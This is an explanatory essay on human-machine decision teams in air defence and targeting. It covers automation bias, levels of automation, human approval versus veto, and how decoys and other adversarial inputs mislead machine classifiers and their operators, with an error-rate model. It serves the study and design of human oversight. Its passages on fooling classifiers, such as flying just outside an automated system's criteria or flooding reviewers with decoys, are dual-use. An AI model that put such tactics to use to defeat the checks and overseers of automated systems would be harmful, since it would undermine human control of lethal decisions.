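# Human-machine teams under deception: who decides, and how errors spread

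## What a human-machine team is and how its information can be corrupted

In a human-machine team, people and machines share a task, very often a decision. The machine gathers and sorts signals and produces a judgment, such as that a track is a missile, a scan shows a tumour or a login looks stolen. A person then decides what to do about it. Armed forces, airlines and hospitals have worked this way for decades, because a machine can process far more signals than a person can, and faster. But the person often sees the situation through the same machine that gives the advice. False information can get into that machine, and in war and computer security, adversaries often try to put it there. The person may then have little else to judge by.

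### A decision in air defence

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent. It was being tracked by a US Army Patriot battery, a ground unit with a radar and surface-to-air missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official British summary, the symbol on the battery crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) coming straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, but received no answer. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

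That minute illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The Patriot's computer acted as a machine adviser, a system that classifies, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Military texts now tend to use the term "AI decision-support system", though many machine advisers run on fixed rules. The operator is the person who receives the advice and acts on it, approves it or overrides it. In the battery, this was the tactical control officer, who held the authority to engage. Systems vary in how much of the decision they really leave to the operator. The crew were working in a fast loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, judging and acting in which the operator has seconds or minutes for each decision.

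The speed of the decision contributed a lot to the shootdown. The Ministry of Defence thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. There was other evidence that the aircraft was friendly: it was flying as one of a pair, and the other Tornado's IFF worked. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. In a minute they could read a symbol and send a challenge, but they probably could not get a second opinion through the relay. The Cove, an Australian Army website that has published a study of the case, describes the officer as "solely reliant on the system recommendation".

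Nobody was trying to fool the Patriot that night, but Ukrainian air-defence crews face the same kind of decision against an opponent who is trying to fool them. In November 2024 the Associated Press' *Operation False Target* described a Russian factory that was making about 40 unarmed decoy drones a day and about 10 armed ones. Some of the decoys carried only rags or foam. The two kinds look the same on radar. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, said a drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. The crews therefore have to jam or shoot at everything, and the decoys are meant to use up their ammunition and attention in this way.

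A decoy of this sort is an adversarial input, meaning information that someone has made, altered or withheld to cause a wrong decision. Little of the information is false. The speed, direction and altitude are correct, but the inference from "this echo looks like an armed drone" to "this is an armed drone" is wrong.

Adversarial input can also reach people directly, without passing through a classifier. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls a night in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk when his side did not know who held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he radioed for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. The call had fooled the listeners, and their reaction revealed who held the trench.

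### Trusting too much, trusting too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, when the available evidence should have led the operator to do otherwise. The operator can make a commission error by acting on wrong advice, or an omission error by missing something because the machine did not flag it.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg's attack on two US Navy F/A-18s is an unusually well-documented commission error. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired on both as they returned to their aircraft carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reconstructs the night from the Navy's investigation. One jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.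 The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to the commanding officer. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Both findings matter for the definition of a commission error, because the picture on the screens was wrong and the crew had enough other evidence to doubt it.

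An omission error can happen when an autopilot stops holding altitude without sounding an alert. The altimeter shows the descent, but the pilot doesn't check it because they have come to rely on the alert.

The Tornado case is hard to classify as automation bias. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report on the system's human side, defines automation bias as unwarranted over-reliance on automation and applies the term to the Patriot operators of 2003. But the stricter definition above requires evidence that should have changed the operator's mind, and the Patriot crew had very little. The men in the aircraft also had little evidence of a problem. The likeliest explanation for the missing IFF reply is a power failure, and some power failures of that equipment produced no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches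 and had no reason to suspect a fault. For both crews, most of the problem lay in the information they received rather than in how they judged it. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, and traces their behaviour to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that people made both omission and commission errors when their decision aids were imperfect. It also found that operators monitored automated systems less closely when other tasks competed for their attention. This complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

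Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake, is rejecting a machine's advice when accepting it would have been better. A Patriot crew would have made this mistake if it had lost faith in its computer after the Tornado shootdown and then held fire against a real missile. A general instruction to trust the machine less is therefore not much use.

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. An operator can lose it at any of those steps. The Navy's investigators found that Gettysburg's commanding officer had "low situational awareness" when he gave the order, and that the team around him was unable to help him regain it.

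### Error, bad data and deception

A machine adviser can be wrong for quite different reasons, and the operator's screen may look identical in every case.

In ordinary machine error, the machine draws the wrong conclusion from sound inputs. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because their writers had drawn on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its own base met those criteria. Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war, nine against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable error rate, but operational tests before the war had already shown that the system misclassified tracks, and this finding never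 made it into operator training.

In other cases the machine reasons correctly from data that are old, missing or mistaken. Gettysburg's IFF display, for example, showed stale returns, and Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shooting. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. Some of the failures came from software faults, which the Navy then found on other ships too, so bad data and machine error are not always easy to separate. The Tornado case involved both. The classification criteria were too loose, and the IFF reply that would have prevented the classification never arrived. The battery could not fall back on the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode because nobody had loaded its codes.

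Deliberate deception differs from the other cases in intent. Someone has arranged the input, even though the machine may be working perfectly and its data may be only a second old. Researchers who study false information draw the same line. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, distinguish misinformation, which is erroneous whatever the intent, from disinformation, which someone spreads on purpose. They add malinformation, which is true information used to do harm, and say that it remains understudied. Adversarial input includes disinformation and malinformation, as well as facts that an opponent withholds.

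Telling these causes apart usually takes an inquiry. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es by mistake while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles, could not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. It also leaves unclear whether a machine's advice played any part. An operator who has a minute to decide is unlikely to distinguish a fault from a missing signal if outsiders cannot do so in days.

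### Why past accuracy is a poor guide to deception

Whether a classification error was caused by deception or by accident matters, even when the immediate result, such as a missile launch, is the same. Operators decide how far to trust a machine mainly from its record, and deception makes that record a less reliable guide in a way that ordinary error mostly does not.

Suppose the inputs to a machine fall into several kinds. Write f for the share of past cases that belonged to a given kind, and e for the machine's error rate on that kind. Then:

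past error rate = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃ + …

The record is an average weighted by the f's. In an invented example, a classifier has handled 1,000 tracks. It classified all 980 tracks of familiar kinds correctly but misclassified 10 of the other 20, which were steep descents with no IFF reply. Its record is therefore 99% correct, and an operator can reasonably trust it to that degree as long as future tracks come in the same mix.

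Now an opponent learns about the steep descents and sends nothing else. The same machine is now wrong half the time, because the opponent has changed the f's. A more inventive opponent would create a kind of track that has never occurred before. Its f in the record is zero, so nobody has measured its e, and it cannot be inferred from the 99%.

Something similar happens in the drone war in Ukraine. According to the Associated Press's sources, decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine in late 2024. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that works from the Ukrainian air force's reports, put them at 38% of 5,131 drones in December 2025. The two figures rest on different sources, so they are weak evidence of a trend. But Russia chooses the proportion of decoys, so any estimate of the chance that a given blip is armed, whether made by a crew or a computer,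 holds only until Russia changes that proportion.

The opponent can also save a trick for when it will do the most harm, whereas an ordinary fault occurs whenever the conditions for it arise. One reason to wait is that a fake signature may work only when it is new. Maurin argues that a system trained on confirmed examples will afterwards label the signature as a fake. He says that this effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, having founded a company that makes decoys. If he is right, a machine's good performance against last month's decoys is weak evidence of how it will perform against a new one.

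The contrast has limits. Ordinary errors cluster too, and Gettysburg's faults did their harm during a real attack, when they were most dangerous. But the Navy could look for those faults and repair them afterwards without anyone working to put them back, and it says it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ship's type of combat system. An opponent, however, can build another decoy when one stops working. The record is still useful under deception because some inputs are difficult or impossible to imitate, but it has to be read separately for each kind of input, considering whether an opponent could produce that kind.

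### Where such teams work, and where the evidence comes from

Air defence offers the clearest cases because the decision loop is short and the outcome is hard to dispute. The same arrangement exists in targeting, where software picks out possible targets from drone footage, and in intelligence analysis, where it sifts more material than analysts could read. In security operations centres, which monitor organisations' computer networks, analysts work through alerts that software has ranked. Radiologists read scans with software that marks suspicious areas. Airline pilots have worked with automated cockpits for longer than most of these professions have worked with automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from its aviation case that interface design contributes to automation bias even in highly trained users.

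Accidents like the Tornado's show what can happen, but they are few, the military reports are often heavily redacted, and the people involved may misremember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through flight scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Witness statements given to an inquiry could contain similar false memories.

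Most of what researchers have measured comes from laboratory tasks and simulators, where they know which advice was wrong and can count how often people followed it. These settings are less realistic than real operations, because a volunteer who misclassifies a track on a laboratory screen puts no lives at risk and may not try as hard as an officer whose mistake could kill someone. Research on deception is even further from real conditions. Allred and colleagues point out that research on false information mostly asks people to judge whether statements are true, with no real-world context or consequence, while the field that studies people at work with machines "has scarcely examined" how such threats affect them.

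## Who holds the decision, on paper and in practice

The officer in charge of the Patriot battery in 2003 had full authority to fire or hold fire, but very little basis for an independent decision. Whenever a machine does part of the work, a person can have formal authority over a decision but little real influence on it. Most laws and policies on human control deal with formal authority, and engineers had a scale for it decades before the current argument about AI weapons.

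### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were studying how people could control undersea robots from the surface. They set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In slightly simplified wording, the levels are:

| Level | Division of the decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator does everything without the computer's help. |
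| 2 | The computer lists all the possible actions. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the list to a few. |
| 4 | The computer suggests one action. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. |
| 6 | The computer gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the operator. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the operator only if the operator asks. |
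| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for that. |
| 10 | The computer does everything and takes no input from the operator. |

The scale describes the choice itself quite well but leaves out the work that comes before it. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

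The Patriot's designers heavily automated three of the four stages. The radar finds and tracks aircraft, the computer classifies them, and the system guides the missile after launch. For the remaining stage, choosing whether to fire, the level of automation depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the operator has to approve each engagement (level 5). In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it (level 6).

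The Maven Smart System is a machine adviser for targeting, built by Palantir for the US military. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), Maven, running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets during this year's war between the United States and Iran. Such a system automates much of the first two stages, because software combines the intelligence and picks out possible targets. At the third stage, it operates at about level 3 when it produces a ranked list, or level 4 when it recommends one option. People then choose, and other units carry out the attack.

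Maven therefore appears lower than Patriot on the ten-level scale, because it only makes suggestions, while a Patriot can fire at the press of a button. But the two systems are much more alike at the first two stages, where false information gets in. A decoy that fools the classifier has most of its effect before anyone has to approve the shot.

### Approval, veto and supervision

"Human control" can refer to three different arrangements. Under approval (level 5), the machine acts only if the operator agrees. Under a veto (level 6), the machine carries out its choice unless the operator stops it in time. Under supervision after the fact (level 7 and above), the operator learns what the machine has done and can change its settings or switch it off, but cannot undo the action. Military writers usually call approval "human in the loop" and a veto "human on the loop", a term they sometimes also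 use for supervision.

Approval and veto arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are busy with another track, confused or too slow. A system that needs approval then holds fire, and a real missile may get through. If the operator only has a veto, the system fires, possibly at a friendly aircraft. Which arrangement is safer depends on which mistake is worse and how long the operator has to decide. There is a good case for requiring approval to strike a building on a target list, because the building will usually still be there the next day. The case for a veto is stronger when a missile is a few seconds away from a ship.

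A veto is also of very little use if there isn't enough time to find contrary evidence. A veto would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had no good reason to use it in the minute they had.

American doctrine may be moving along this scale. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The principles describe an expected change from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Monitoring could mean that a person can veto an action or only that a person reviews it afterwards, which is the important difference for an operator with seconds to decide. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the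 department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine passage concerns the future.

### What the machine settles before the operator decides

An adviser at level 3 or 4 leaves the choice to a person but still influences it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems structure the decision before the person gets involved, and they illustrate this with an invented case.

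Analysts ask a software adviser to find and rank targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and posts by local civilians about unusual military movements. For each target on its ranked list, it gives a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for new options that use only the aircraft and weapons already nearby. The new option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the software estimates the harm again. The officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that estimate against the chance that the target will escape.

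Everyone in this case does their job and the software works as intended, but the machine has selected what the people see. The analyst can reject a bad entry on the list but will struggle to notice a better target that is missing from it. The ranking also draws attention to the top of the list. The machine affects the pace of the decision too. It can produce new options within moments and the target is about to leave, so asking for more time clearly risks losing the target. The officer, the commander and the lawyer all rely on the same estimate of civilian harm, so their three signatures are not separate checks on whether it is right. An opponent who wrote some of those civilian posts would have influenced all three people without interfering with the approval process.

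Human staff have always had this kind of power over commanders. A general sees the maps and options that staff officers choose to prepare, and nobody concludes that the general has no authority. Summers answers that AI produces a conclusion faster than anyone can question it, whereas earlier technologies, with a few exceptions such as automated air defences, changed only the information that went into a decision and left a person to reach the conclusion at human speed. This is a good point about speed but less convincing as a claim about all AI advice. A commander with an hour to spare can question a ranked list much as they would question a staff officer, provided the list comes with its sources and someone on the team can check them.

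### A measure of the operator's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on how much of an outcome comes from the operator. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role responsibility, meaning the duties for which an operator has to answer, from causal responsibility, meaning the operator's actual contribution to what happens. They measure the second. For a machine that classifies targets and an operator who decides whether to engage, the formula is:

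Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (engage or not) and Y is the machine's classification. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z) is an outsider's uncertainty about the outcome before learning anything, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows the machine's classification. In the model, the remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. The operator's responsibility is 0 if the outcome always matches the classification, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the classification doesn't help predict the outcome.

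Suppose a machine labels half of all tracks hostile, and the operator follows the label nine times in ten, whichever label it is. H(Z) is 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. If the operator follows the label 99 times in 100, the share falls to 8%.

Douer and Meyer then worked out how a perfectly rational operator would behave. They assumed that the operator and the machine each see a different feature of the target, and compared their sensitivity, or how well each can tell targets from everything else. When the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share dropped below 20%, and at more than three times it was close to zero. When the two were equally sensitive, the share was 40–60% if both were good and 60–80% if both were poor. Approval and veto could produce the same score, because in both cases the operator has the same information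 and makes the final decision. That result leaves out time, which is the main practical difference between the two arrangements.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator then presses the button, the milk is lost. The operator can climb up and look inside, but this takes 15 minutes.

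Only about one sensor alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that, without the sensors, they could tell whether a container was empty nine times out of ten, mainly by remembering when they last filled it. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. An unnecessary check costs 750 shekels in lost production, and a wrongful flush costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking (0.998 × 750) and about 11 for flushing (0.002 × 5,040, before rounding), so the operator should always press the button. The sensor then fully determines the action, so H(Z | Y) and the operator's responsibility are both zero.

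The researchers described a costly false alert to five people at the dairy. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible, and a production worker judged him similarly. Five people are too few to show how common this reaction is. The managers also argued that the operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier, an option the calculation left out. But on the dairy's own figures, the call would be worth making only if it cost less than about 11 shekels and the operator already had doubts.

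In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator's position to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

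The responsibility measure reflects how much influence an operator has, not whether that influence is any good, so an operator who disregarded the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. It also assumes, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, a stable world in which the operator knows how reliable the machine is. An opponent can break that assumption. If a saboteur at the dairy short-circuited sensors, the advice to press the button every time would hold only until about one alert in 60 was false. Beyond that point, an operator with doubts should climb the ladder, and their share of the outcome would rise above zero. An operator whose judgment ordinarily adds almost nothing may therefore be very useful under deception, but only if they have their own source of information and somebody tells them that conditions have changed.

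### The time budget

A person can review only so many recommendations in an hour. Let n be the number of reviewers working at once and r the number of targets that the machine proposes per hour. The time available for each target is then:

minutes per target = 60n / r

A hypothetical team of four reviewers, who each need 15 minutes to check a target properly, can check 16 targets an hour. If new software proposes 80 an hour, they can either spend three minutes on each or check 16 properly and leave 64. If every attack needs a reviewer's approval, the 64 wait and some of them escape. If attacks go ahead unless a reviewer vetoes them, the military attacks 64 targets that nobody has checked.

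In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of CSET describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. She also reports that about 20 people with Maven could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people made the 1,000 decisions, they would have an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for each. If a lawyer and a commander both had to review a target, they would have to share that time. Many dismissals would be easy, and 1,000 an hour was a goal rather than a rate recorded in combat.

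The budget also shows how much attention decoys use up. If the invented team above receives 80 false targets on top of its 80 real ones, the review time for each target falls from three minutes to 90 seconds. Even if the reviewers reject every decoy, the decoys have worked, because the real targets have had less scrutiny.

More staff and better checking tools would help. Software can show the reviewer the relevant image and its source immediately, which might cut a 15-minute check to five. The effect depends on whether the time saved goes into better checks or more targets. According to NDTV, the revised American doctrine predicts that AI will shorten the time from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations".

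### The rules in December 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people read it that way. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews.

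Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out the systems that now matter most. It covers weapons, but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software preserves human judgment because it does not itself use force. The directive may still cover advisory software built into a weapon, since its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing potential targets to an operator. A headquarters system like Maven, which can feed many different weapons, is much harder to fit into that definition. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to advisory software, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage.

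Pentagon officials want changes too, for different reasons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". He cited adversaries' abilities and lessons from Iran, and expected the rules to change more often. In early June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, and the 2023 text remains the latest known version.

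The European Union's AI Act directly covers AI systems that advise people, except those that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article mentions automation bias by name. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a watchlist, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

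For nuclear weapons there is only a political statement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it has no means of verification and covers only the final decision. Either country could keep its promise and still give its leader only a few minutes to respond to a warning produced by an AI system.

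Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N.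 talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

Even a binding treaty might not cover machine advisers. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A system that recommends 80 targets an hour to four tired reviewers falls outside that description, because a person approves each attack. The existing laws of war apply to any attack, whatever software the attacker uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties imply some minimum level of checking, but neither they nor the newer rules set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets per reviewer.

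### What human approval is worth

One argument for having a person approve every attack comes from the laws of war. Deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate requires a judgment about values as well as facts, and the Red Cross argues that countries should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Requiring approval also means that the system doesn't fire if communications fail or the operator is confused. Deception strengthens the argument, because a person may have information that the opponent has not corrupted, whether from a phone, a window or a memory of yesterday's briefing. Douer and Meyer's model supports this, since it gives an operator with separate and equally good information around half of the influence on the outcome.

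An approval requirement is much less useful when the operator sees only what the machine displays, which is why some critics think it can do harm. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, took this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies on the oversight of algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and shift the blame for the systems' errors to front-line staff. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

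Witnesses gave Congress a similar warning about weapons on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools among the concerns.

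The criticism of approval as a formality is persuasive, but even a reviewer who catches only one error in 20 prevents some wrongful attacks. Approval becomes dangerous when officials count on that reviewer to catch nearly every error, and so accept a less reliable machine or a faster pace. Green's evidence comes from civilian offices, where staff usually have more time than an air-defence crew and don't face decoys. Both differences probably make review harder for an operator in a fast loop.

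In some cases there is no time for a useful human decision. Michael gave the example of an interceptor in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile separates into decoys and several munitions. Machine speed is a defence against deception here, because waiting for a person would give the decoys time to appear. Summers accepts that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions that people set beforehand. In such a system, people make their decision when they set those conditions.

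The argument depends on how well those limits work. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also seemed to be limits, but a Tornado flying home met them. Narrow criteria reduce the risk of hitting a friend, but an opponent who learns them can fly just outside them or send cheap objects that meet them. Automatic fire makes most sense where the machine defends a small area, friendly aircraft can be kept out of it, and a mistaken shot would waste little more than the interceptor. Intercepting a missile over another country's territory also requires speed, but it fails the last condition because a mistake could start a war.

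Summers doubts that Western militaries can preserve their present form of oversight at machine speed. He would keep human judgment but change where it is used, and he wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay human. British targeting practice already separates two of these. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the military should make it. A classifier's accuracy can't settle the policy question, because even a lawful strike can anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement, divide a coalition or turn a local community against the soldiers who depend on it for intelligence.

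This approach fits the available time better than requiring people to carefully review every target at every stage. If 64 of the invented team's 80 hourly targets were routine, the four reviewers could give the other 16 their full 15 minutes. But if the same machine decides which targets are routine, an opponent who makes a difficult case look routine no longer has to fool a reviewer, because no person will see it. A rule based on facts that the machine does not estimate, such as the distance to a school on an independently maintained map, would be harder to exploit, though only while the map is up to date. The team could also check a random sample of the routine cases. At 15 minutes per check, one extra reviewer could examine four of the 64 each hour.

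## How machine errors and operator errors combine in one decision

An operator who has to approve a machine's recommendations will catch some of its mistakes but also reject some correct recommendations. Whether this review helps the team depends on how often the operator does each and how often the machine is wrong. A short calculation shows how deception can turn a useful adviser into a harmful one.

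### The team's error rate

In a decision with two options, such as engaging a track or holding fire, the machine recommends one option and the operator either follows the recommendation or chooses the other. Let m be the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong. The wrongful acceptance rate, a, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the operator follows. The wrongful override rate, b, is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects.

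The team can go wrong in two ways. Either the machine is wrong and the operator follows it, which happens in m × a of all cases, or the machine is right and the operator overrules it, which happens in (1 − m) × b. Both can't happen in the same case, so the team's error rate is the sum:

E = m·a + (1 − m)·b

With three or more options, the formula would need another term, because an operator could reject a wrong recommendation and then pick a different wrong option.

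The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an operator working alone makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

| Situation | m | a | b | Team's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 5.4% |
| Deception misleads the machine | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 29.2% |
| The same false picture also misleads the operator | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 37.2% |
| The attack has ended, but the operator has lost trust | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 20.5% |

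In 1,000 decisions under normal conditions, the machine makes 50 mistakes. The operator catches 15 of them but wrongly overrules 19 good recommendations, so the team makes 54 mistakes, far fewer than the 200 the operator would make alone but slightly more than the machine's 50.

Under deception the team makes 292 mistakes and would do better with the machine switched off. The break-even point is where the team's error rate equals the operator's own 20%:

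0.70m + 0.02(1 − m) = 0.20, so m ≈ 0.26

The adviser therefore helps this operator only while it is wrong in fewer than about 26% of cases. But the operator can't see the adviser's error rate, m. An operator who knew that m was now 40% would follow the adviser less readily, and the opponent aims to keep the operator from finding out.

An operator who seems to add nothing, like the one at the dairy, can prevent many mistakes under deception. In normal conditions, the operator in this example adds four mistakes per 1,000 decisions compared with the machine alone. In the first attack, they prevent 108 of the machine's 400 mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad, the team does better with the operator as long as such attacks affect more than about 4% of decisions. The case for the operator is much weaker when the false picture misleads them too, because they then prevent only 28 mistakes.

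In the last row of the table, the machine is as good as it was before the attack, but the operator now almost ignores it, so the team is back to roughly the operator's own error rate. An opponent may therefore still benefit from having fooled the machine once, even after losing the ability to fool it again.

### Why the two rates change

The formula always holds for a finished set of decisions, but it predicts future ones poorly if a and b change. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Position*, a review and simulation study of attacks on human-AI decisions, that both do change, because people adjust their reliance to the machine's recent performance, the risk and the time available. They also point out that an attacker who fools the machine still needs the person to act on the wrong output.

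A model from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, helps to show what a is made of. They assume that a person forms their own view first and keeps it if the machine agrees. If the machine disagrees, the person sometimes switches. Let h be the operator's own error rate on the cases that the machine gets wrong, and w the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts when it contradicts their own view. In a two-way choice:

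a = h + (1 − h)·w

The first term covers cases where the operator would have made the same mistake anyway, and the second covers cases where the machine's output led them to abandon the right answer. If h is 0.20 and a has its illustrative value of 0.70, w is about 0.63.

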